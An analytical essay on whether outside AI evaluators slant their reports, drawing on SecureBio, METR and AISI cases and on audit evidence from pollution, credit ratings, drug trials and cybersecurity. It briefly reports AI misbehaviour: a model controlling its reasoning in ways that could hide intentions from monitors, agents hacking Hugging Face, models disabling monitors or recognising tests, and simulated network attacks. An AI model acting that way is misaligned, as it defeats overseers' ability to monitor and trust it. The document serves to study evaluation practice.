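SecureBio has published rules to protect what it writes. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up in its public reports. Labs see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but SecureBio doesn't let them remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If it removes something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it releases its own report beside the lab's so readers don't see its findings out of context.

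These rules cannot give SecureBio more days or a different version of the model. They also seem to conflict with OpenAI's published contract terms, which require the company's written approval before publication. Unless SecureBio negotiated better terms, its right to publish an unfavourable finding before release depends on OpenAI's approval.

The lab publishes the system card and has the final say over how it presents outside findings. The account can still be unflattering. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported AISI's finding that Astra obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That much control over its written reasoning may make it easier for a model to hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI also reported that AISI had too little time for a deeper analysis and made no claim about how well monitors could oversee Astra overall.

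A lab can also change its card after publication. Six days after the launch, OpenAI made Astra's card more cautious by adding a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not prove that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart that it thought might confuse readers, and recorded both changes in a public log. But journalists who covered Astra on launch day had read the earlier version.

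### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how these pressures affect an unpaid evaluator. For this assessment of possible rogue deployments, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents they used internally.

Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab. The lab then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the labs a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

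None of the four labs had a veto over the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports to a lab for approval, so the change made METR more independent. METR also says it had more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had in the past.

But until a lab approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had left. A lab could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR marked these redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it describes that judgement as subjective.

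Because labs could leave silently, outsiders cannot tell whether the four named participants were the only labs that took part. For example, METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens for its work, but xAI is not one of the four. Nothing suggests that xAI joined and then left, but readers could not tell if it had.

METR says in a footnote that its need for good working relationships with the labs affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims and tried not to invite "salient comparisons" between the labs on capabilities or safety. METR adds that the omitted claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it stands by its conclusions.

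A careful editor would cut weak and irrelevant claims about anyone, so omitting these slants the report only if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak. The redactions may matter more, because they removed interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not always mark where. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from any exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This can be true even if the published evidence looks weaker than the evidence METR saw. It is harder to say whether this makes readers more or less worried, because some of METR's key claims were worrying and others were reassuring.

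The decision to avoid comparisons probably has a clearer effect. If one lab supervised its agents much less carefully than the others, customers and lawmakers would want to know which lab it was. When a report describes only the industry as a whole, that lab avoids criticism and the most careful lab gets no credit. Labs also have less reason to improve, since one that falls behind isn't publicly identified.

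METR could reasonably accept these terms. A lab that feared a public ranking might have refused to take part, leaving METR with less evidence about that lab's internal agents. METR does not claim that the pilot provided robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what labs disclose to the assessor and the public.

One reader argued in a comment on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right. METR could not have written the report without the labs. The labs presumably gained some credibility by taking part, but any of them could have left and lost little, because nobody would have known.

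### Does criticism cost evaluators their access?

Some evaluators have kept their access after publishing criticism. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra before release, even though SecureBio had criticised how GPT-5.5 handled dangerous requests. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May, and in August it published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecureBio had little time to test Astra, but this doesn't look like a punishment, since AISI was also short of time.

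These cases count against the idea that labs routinely drop their critics. But they are weak evidence about access in general, because evaluators that lost access are harder to find, especially if they follow confidentiality rules like METR's. An evaluator may also soften a report to protect its access, even if no lab has ever threatened to withdraw it.

An evaluator's politeness toward a lab is weak evidence of whether this has happened. SecureBio ended its post on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and saying it looked forward to further work with labs. But in the same post it reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best models refused more than 90%.

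### Friends and shared offices

Evaluators and lab employees often know each other. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Some of the METR staff and collaborators directly involved in the project that NPR examined had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

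A ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. He has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government.

Personal ties can make evaluators uncomfortable about embarrassing a lab, and evaluators who may want a job there have another reason to be tactful. But the effect of a personal tie depends partly on what the person at the lab wants, and not all lab employees want reassuring findings. For example, an Anthropic employee started a project in which a METR researcher worked inside the company and attacked its systems for monitoring AI agents. The project exposed weaknesses, and METR used the findings in its Frontier Risk Report.

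### Do labs explain why a result means a model is safe?

Most readers need someone to interpret a test score for them, and in a system card the lab does this. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the labs' safety practices.

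OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still judged that the model was below its threshold for strong protections and did not explain how it reached that conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant.

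Stein-Perlman also argued that labs underestimate their models' capabilities because their elicitation is weak. When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, performance rose from 5% to 100%. He said he had cherry-picked his examples because the labs had published too little for a systematic analysis.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a more systematic study of the labs' reporting, supports part of his complaint. It compares the labs' reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 8 of 22 applicable criteria for one biology test and 11 of 20 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. The best result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23.

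By September 2026, OpenAI had answered much of the criticism for biology. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects practical laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting, to be one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It gives thresholds for its tests of these skills and shows how the results led to its decision. On SecureBio's virology questions, for instance, the threshold was 31%, the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%.

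Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability, which requires strong safeguards. On one of the three, it exceeded the 80% threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from about 63% to 90%. This choice favours caution because it makes the model look more dangerous. OpenAI also says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion, which partly meets Stein-Perlman's request that labs explain what would change their minds.

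OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls short of "Critical", the next level up, is harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI based that conclusion on four tests of biological design, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. Three of the tests were new, replacing two older ones that OpenAI considered less useful. It still published Astra's results on the old tests, but it chose the new ones, set their thresholds and interpreted the scores itself.

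Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, check its reasoning as well as its results for part of its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if its models automated research and development. METR revised its review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. It published both versions with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if further changes by Anthropic materially affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see how METR's assessment changed, which they cannot do when a lab and an evaluator settle the wording in private.

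## Do the incentives push towards alarm or towards reassurance?

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that evaluators benefit from dramatic capability results in two ways. The results bring attention, because journalists, company founders and social media users want to hear about frightening things a new model can do. The lab may also welcome them, because evidence that a model can hack or scheme is evidence that it is powerful. Leicht thinks labs encourage such results through the access they grant and the findings they feature in system cards. Evaluators then have reason to run the tests most likely to produce dramatic results, and to lead with those results when they publish.

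On his account, an evaluator gains much less from careful propensity work, such as spending weeks measuring how often a model misbehaves. Readers may notice whether a model "could", "can" or "will" misbehave, but misbehaving in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as misbehaving in 50%.

Leicht gives no data for this, and he blames the media, politics and the labs as well as the evaluators. His argument is most convincing for hacking and biology, because the skills that make a model dangerous there also make it useful for legitimate work. It is less convincing for scheming. He thinks findings of scheming support OpenAI's claim to be on track to artificial general intelligence, and an investor might see them that way, but a company looking for an agent to handle its accounts probably would not.

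The more familiar worry is that paid assessors will try to please their clients. A lab about to release a model usually wants to hear that the release can go ahead, and even evaluators that refuse its fees depend on it for access to its models.

### A small model of slant

The simple algebraic model below combines the two pressures. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so it doesn't estimate how any evaluator behaves.

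Suppose an evaluator has a result and can choose how far its presentation departs from what the result supports. Call that slant b. A positive b means the presentation is too alarming, a negative b means it is too reassuring, and at zero it matches the evidence. The evaluator chooses the b that maximises

A·b − C·b − (k/2)·b²

Here A is the gain from each unit of alarm, such as press coverage, donations or customers for a security product. C is the loss from displeasing the client with each unit of alarm, such as a lost contract or a shorter testing period next time. The last term is the expected penalty for being caught, and k sets its size. Because b is squared, doubling the slant quadruples the penalty, which is the same whether the slant is towards alarm or reassurance.

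A small increase in b changes the net reward at the rate A − C and the cost of being caught at the rate k·b. The evaluator does best where the two rates are equal, so b = (A − C)/k.

| Situation | A | C | k | Best slant b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matters more than the client | 3 | 1 | 4 | +0.5 |
| The client matters more than attention | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Attention matters more, and exposure costs twice as much | 3 | 1 | 8 | +0.25 |
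| The client matters more, and exposure costs twice as much | 1 | 3 | 8 | −0.25 |

The direction of the slant depends only on whether A or C is larger. A higher k shrinks the slant but cannot reverse or remove it. When A and C are equal, the best slant is zero, even if the evaluator could easily get away with exaggeration. An evaluator could therefore publish balanced reports because two strong pressures happened to cancel, and a new investor or the loss of a large client could upset that balance.

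A and C also vary with the kind of finding. A lab loses little from an impressive capability score and may even gain, which would make C negative. With A at 3, C at −1 and k at 4, the slant rises to +1. A failed safeguard is a fault in something the lab built, so C is probably large. The model therefore predicts that evaluators who depend on labs will sound alarmed about capability and reserved about failed safeguards.

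There are exceptions. A lab has less reason to welcome a capability score that pushes an AI model over a threshold in the lab's own safety policy. An evaluator that sells protection gains customers when someone else's safeguards fail, which raises A for exactly the findings where the incentive model predicts reserve. For propensity findings, the prediction depends on whether Leicht is right that labs benefit from evidence of scheming.

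Testing the prediction requires an independent measure of what each result supports. Without one, an evaluator's report might be alarming simply because the model is. SecureBio's published criticism of GPT-5.5 counts against the prediction, but a single case is weak evidence about evaluators in general.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is honest motives. Many people take up this work because they want to know whether AI is safe, and someone who dislikes misleading others will choose a slant closer to zero than the formula gives. But a sincere researcher who is already convinced that AI is very dangerous may still read an ambiguous result as a bad sign, even with nothing to gain from it.

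The model also takes the finding as given. In practice, the evaluator or its funder first chooses what to test. An evaluator can describe every result accurately and still give the public a distorted picture if it never runs the tests whose results would be unwelcome.

The model has only one audience, whereas a real evaluator can be blunt in its private report to a lab and mild in the public version. Evaluators also don't always control how their findings are presented. In *Outsider Oversight*, a study of what AI auditing can learn from other fields, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that companies can use even a sound audit to disguise deeper failures. Their example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that used a method from the American Civil Liberties Union to claim perfect accuracy across demographic groups. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how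 Clearview had collected people's faces.

Finally, a single k is too simple, because a lab can often check a number by rerunning the test, but it is much harder to prove that "concerning" was the wrong word. If this is right, slant should show up more in the wording around results than in the results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

There seem to be no experiments on the incentives of AI evaluators, so the best evidence comes from older industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

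The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning the plants.
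- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Towards the end, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they put only 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers put 59% over it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, possibly because writing down a passing figure was cheaper than measuring. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than the researchers' estimate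 of the cost of a proper audit for most plants.

The four changes made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people. Average emissions at plants in the reformed system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

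The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. The package also didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

Gujarat already had rules against this kind of dishonesty. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants still chose their auditors, so an auditor could win business by becoming known as lenient. Published principles may not prevent the same problem among AI evaluators while labs choose whom to invite.

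The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Plant owners always want a low reading, but a lab may be pleased with a high capability score, so the comparison is more useful for safeguard tests than for capability tests. Auditors in Gujarat also sold a fairly standard service and competed strongly on price, while a lab may struggle to replace a specialist in virology or hacking. Finally, many of those auditors apparently invented figures, whereas the fear about AI evaluators is mainly that they choose their words, comparisons and tests to suit someone, which is harder to detect than a false number.

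AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than the plant audits in Gujarat, where engineers could visit about ten days after the auditor and use the same equipment. Rechecking a pre-release AI evaluation requires the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and only the lab can supply it. In their survey of audits in other fields, Raji and colleagues found that auditors in every system had some way to see confidential information, and that nearly all the systems had specific standards for the audit's scope. Outside evaluators of AI models often lack both this access and such standards.

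### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, offer a natural experiment because two of them changed who paid for ratings at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

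While only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, roughly equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point relative to safer debt. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which made the conflict of interest greater.

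The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that a general change in the bond market explains the rise. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also share more private information with it, and later research found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default. Similarly, a lab may share more about a model with an evaluator it has close commercial ties to, and that information may justify a more reassuring report.

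The bond evidence is a better guide than the Gujarat trial to how large an effect ordinary fees might have. When issuers began to pay S&P, its ratings moved by a fraction of a category, and only where the incentive was greater. That shift was easier to detect because bond ratings use a common scale and two agencies often rate the same bond. AI evaluators mostly publish different tests in different formats, so a shift of similar size would be very hard to notice. There are also few labs, so one unhappy client may matter more to an evaluator than one unhappy issuer mattered to S&P.

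Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. In it, Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies, and rated the quality of the evidence for each finding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

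Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The evidence was of moderate quality for the first finding and low quality for the second.

The review found no sign that sponsored studies used weaker methods on the usual measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies more often reported properly hiding from participants or researchers which treatment each patient received. Cochrane concluded that standard checks for bias could not explain the difference. An AI evaluator might likewise preregister its tests, separate its tuning tasks from its scoring tasks, and still produce results that suit whoever paid.

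The finding most relevant to framing is that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies (interval 0.70 to 0.98). This fits the idea that people have more freedom with wording than with numbers, but the finding rests on only six papers, and the upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of 303 trials funded only by industry, compared with 80.1% of 106 trials funded partly by industry. This difference need not mean that sponsorship biased any single trial, because a company may pay the whole cost only when it expects its product to succeed.

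Drug companies often design and run the trials they pay for, so an outside AI evaluator with its own methods should be less exposed to its funder's influence. The larger difference is that a drug trial measures benefits and harms separately, and the company wants more benefit and less harm, whereas one score in a dangerous-capability evaluation can stand for both. The Cochrane review is also least informative about harms, the nearest equivalent to AI danger. Its estimate for harms came from only four papers, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been either more or less likely to report harms in a way that favoured the product.

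### When alarm sells

In each of those cases, the paying client wanted a reassuring answer. Cybersecurity companies have often had an incentive to raise alarm instead, because they sell protection against the threats they describe.

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft, examined how researchers had estimated what cybercrime costs the public. Public claims made within about two years of each other ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. They traced much of the problem to the way surveys scale up individual answers. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

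An honest victim cannot cancel out that claim, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Errors can therefore raise the estimate without limit but lower it only slightly. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, analysts removed two respondents whose losses did not appear to come from identity theft. Keeping those two would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion, making it about three times as large.

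The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 2% of people have been victims, a survey of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. If losses among those 20 are as unequal as wealth is in the United States, one person can account for about half the total. Victims may also be more eager than others to answer a survey about the crime. One survey of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, put the share of victims about ten times higher than estimates from other methods.

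Florêncio and Herley show how alarming numbers can arise without intent to deceive. They do not show that security companies inflated the figures to sell products, and they quote earlier researchers who wrote that security vendors and police had a "vested interest in under- or over-reporting". But commercial interest may still affect which numbers companies question, because a company that sells protection has less reason to question an implausibly large number than an implausibly small one.

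AI evaluators run tests and rarely rely on people's reports of their losses. They can see most of the failures, and a score on a fixed set of questions cannot exceed 100%. The lopsided arithmetic applies better to open-ended measures. A time horizon has no natural ceiling, so a few false successes on long tasks can raise it a lot, as METR found with GPT-5.4. The arithmetic also applies to demonstrations, where an evaluator may try many times and describe the one attempt that worked. This can fairly show that an ability exists, but readers who aren't told the number of attempts will overestimate its reliability.

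Security companies also influence public opinion by choosing which threats to write about. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centres. They argue that the vendors' free reports mainly advertise two paid products, fuller private reports and protection services. A detailed account of a dramatic attack on an important victim shows the vendor's skill to customers who fear being next. A former researcher at the security company Kaspersky described the purpose of such reports as a "PR-coup".

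If commercial incentives shape what cybersecurity vendors report, vendors should write less about victims who can't afford to hire them. According to the technology site iGuRu (2020), researchers found that only 82 of 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as dissidents and campaign groups, and only 22 focused on them. Most of the independent reports did focus on these threats. The researchers also followed three hacking operations against civil society, one attributed to Russia and two to China, and found selective reporting even in the case where they least expected it.

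However, the independent reports are not a neutral benchmark. Some of these centres exist to study threats to civil society, and Deibert had worked on an early investigation by one of them, Citizen Lab. Nobody knows what share of hacking is aimed at civil society, so we can't tell from the counts how far the vendors' reports depart from the truth. Still, the counts show that organisations with different missions and sources of income describe the same field very differently.

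Vendors' reports can produce this effect even if each one is accurate. The public reads about sophisticated attacks on governments and large companies but little about the hacking of a lone dissident. SecureWorld, a security trade publication, quotes the researchers' objection that this picture wrongly implies a steady relationship between technical sophistication and threat level. Capability test results can mislead readers in the same way. A model that solves a very hard hacking challenge makes a better headline than one that helps a violent husband break into his wife's phone, though the second may do more harm for some time.

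Security vendors' threat reports are probably the closest parallel to reports from evaluators that also sell defences. But a vendor can usually investigate an attack and publish its findings without the attacker's permission, while an evaluator of an unreleased model needs the lab's permission to begin, and often to publish. Such an evaluator may therefore not be as free to alarm people, particularly about a client's own failures.

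The evidence for slant towards reassurance is stronger. It includes a randomised trial and a study of a change in payment, with a good benchmark, while the evidence for slant towards alarm consists of error-prone surveys and counts of what companies chose to publish. This difference may exist only because researchers can more easily catch an auditor who hides pollution than a security company that exaggerates a threat nobody can measure, so it does not show that reassurance is the stronger pressure on AI evaluators.

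### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators can reasonably reply that their main asset is their reputation, and that an evaluator that exaggerates or conceals danger will lose it once people find out. Journalists will stop calling, donors will fund other groups, and labs will gain little from citing tests that nobody trusts. In the model, a valuable reputation means a high k, which keeps the slant small.

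Credit rating agencies made the same defence after the 2007 financial crisis, when critics accused them of rating complex securities based on risky mortgages too leniently. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested the argument with a mathematical model in *Rating the raters* and found that concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. An agency that earns a lot from simpler work would lose much of that income in a scandal. One that earns mostly from complex ratings may make enough from lenient ones to justify the risk. Mathis and colleagues therefore recommend changing how agencies are paid.

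Specialist AI evaluators seem unlikely to meet this condition. Testing frontier models is complex work, and for some evaluators it may be most of their business. Irregular and Apollo Research do not publish what share of their income comes from labs, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true of them. A large consulting firm would meet the condition more easily, because it could lose customers in many other fields after a scandal over AI evaluations. However, such a firm may have other commercial ties to the lab, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

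Investors can also make an assessor focus more on the short term. In congressional hearings after the crisis, Moody's employees testified that the company's culture had changed when it became publicly traded, and alleged that it had sacrificed its reputation for short-term profit. Testimony from employees of one company doesn't prove that shareholders generally have this effect. But a good reputation earns money over many years, so an investor who plans to sell in five has less reason to protect it.

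Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic about reputation. In their model, concern for reputation leads agencies to give sound assessments even when issuers pay, and they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than who pays. They still expect some distortion, because a company that buys a rating doesn't have to reveal it. AI evaluation has almost the same problem. Labs decide which outside findings to include in a system card, so the public record can be slanted even if every evaluator is honest.

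Reputation also depends on people eventually learning who was right. Investors can compare bond ratings with thousands of repayments and defaults over the years. If an evaluator warns that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, but the safeguards may also have worked, or nobody with the necessary skill may have tried. A reassuring report is easier to disprove after a disaster, but by then the harm matters more than the evaluator's reputation.

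Leicht worries that exaggeration will eventually harm the whole field. Labs have repeatedly released models alongside alarming test results, with no visible effect on the release. Opponents of regulation can point out that evaluators worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway and that nothing terrible happened. If people stop listening to evaluators, honest ones suffer as much as those that exaggerated. An evaluator that exaggerates therefore gets the attention for itself but shares the harm with the rest of the field.

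The effect of reputation also depends on whose good opinion an evaluator needs. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency was valuable because polluters hired the auditors. An AI evaluator may want labs to think it discreet, donors to think it important and journalists to think it quotable. Each group will reward accuracy only as far as it can recognise it. Labs are best able to recognise it, but they have little reason to complain when an evaluator makes a model sound safer than the evidence supports.

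## How can one test result support both an alarming and a calm headline?

An evaluator can mislead readers without writing anything false, because a test score can change while the model stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) names four influences on the score besides the model: how the evaluator draws out the model's abilities, how it scores the answers, which threat it has in mind and how it samples the model's behaviour.

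The evaluator also has to choose a verb. Saying that a model "did" something reports an event. Saying that it "can" do it claims an ability, which one genuine success may be enough to support. Saying that it "tends to" do it claims a rate, which takes many trials to establish.

### Retries, scenarios and small samples

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a test server each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, so this model has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@50 of about 64%. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models at the Chinese retailer JD, treats pass@k with a large k as a measure of the limits of a model's ability, and pass@1 as a rough measure of its reliability.

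Now suppose an evaluator tests a model in 20 scenarios, and the model has a 5% chance in each of doing something striking by fluke, such as disabling its monitoring. The chance that nothing striking happens is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the evaluator again has about a 64% chance of getting at least one striking result to report.

Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten attempts. The observed rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, as would three or fewer if it were 65%.

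An evaluator could describe each of these results in several ways, all of them true:

| Result | Alarming | Calm | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 50 attempts | The model broke into the server on its own. | The model failed in 98% of its attempts. | The model broke in once in 50 attempts, so the danger depends on whether an attacker can keep retrying unnoticed. |
| 1 striking act in 20 scenarios | The model switched off its monitor. | The model left its monitor alone in 19 of 20 scenarios. | The model switched off its monitor in one of 20 scenarios, and in 2 of 50 repeats of that scenario. |
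| 3 successes in 10 attempts | The model can take over a simulated company network. | The model usually failed to take over the network. | The model took over an undefended test network in 3 of 10 attempts, so true rates from about 7% to 65% are plausible. |

The two 64% figures warrant different conclusions. One genuine break-in shows that the model has the ability, and an attacker with 50 tries may well get the same result. But if a model acts oddly once in 20 scenarios, the act is possible, yet there is little evidence that the model tends to do it. To find that out, the evaluator has to repeat the scenario, which takes time and may make the finding less newsworthy.

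The third result has a real counterpart in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had Anthropic's model attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

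Two news sites covered this result in opposite tones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* has an alarming headline, but it includes the important qualifier "weakly defended", and the summary below it mentions that there were no defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* is calmer but strays further from the evidence. It reports a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested hardened networks.

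Small samples also make rankings unreliable. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Two models with an identical true success rate of 25% would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons, so 3 against 2 is almost no evidence of which is better. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on AISI's expert-level tasks, 71.4% against 68.6%, so a writer could truthfully put either model first.

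A doubled score can be weak evidence of progress when it comes from only a few attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of progress.

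### How hard should an evaluator push?

Elicitation can change a score substantially. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, therefore argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is a claim about only one testing set-up.

Strong elicitation is legitimate when the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Attackers can retry, build tools and, if they obtain the model, retrain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one lab's policy that elicitation effort should reflect the resources of the attackers the lab has in mind. The reviewers scored the lab 75% on this point and asked for more detail about those resources.

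OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but runs safety evaluations, such as those for forbidden content, at the lowest settings because most people use the model that way. Both choices are defensible, but readers will be too worried if they take the capability scores as typical, and too relaxed if they take the safety scores as a worst case.

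The term "upper bound" is also too strong, and AISI's phrase "at least capable" is more accurate. An evaluator's best score shows that the model can do at least that well, but someone with more money or skill may get a better result from it. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

How reassuring it is when a model fails a dangerous-capability test depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test reveals the ability 95% of the time when the model has it, a failure lowers the chance to about 5%. If the test reveals it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 41%. The evaluator could truthfully report "We found no evidence of the ability" in both cases.

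*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes estimating this detection rate with a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. A new model may still behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, in which case its failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than the calculation suggests.

### What surrounds the model

A model with dangerous knowledge can still look safe if its safeguards make it refuse harmful requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) compared four models on dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge questions. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. The two models would look equally dangerous in an article about knowledge,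 but o1 would look safe in one about refusals. That safety depends on the refusals continuing, and someone who stole o1 could retrain it to comply while keeping its knowledge of chemistry.

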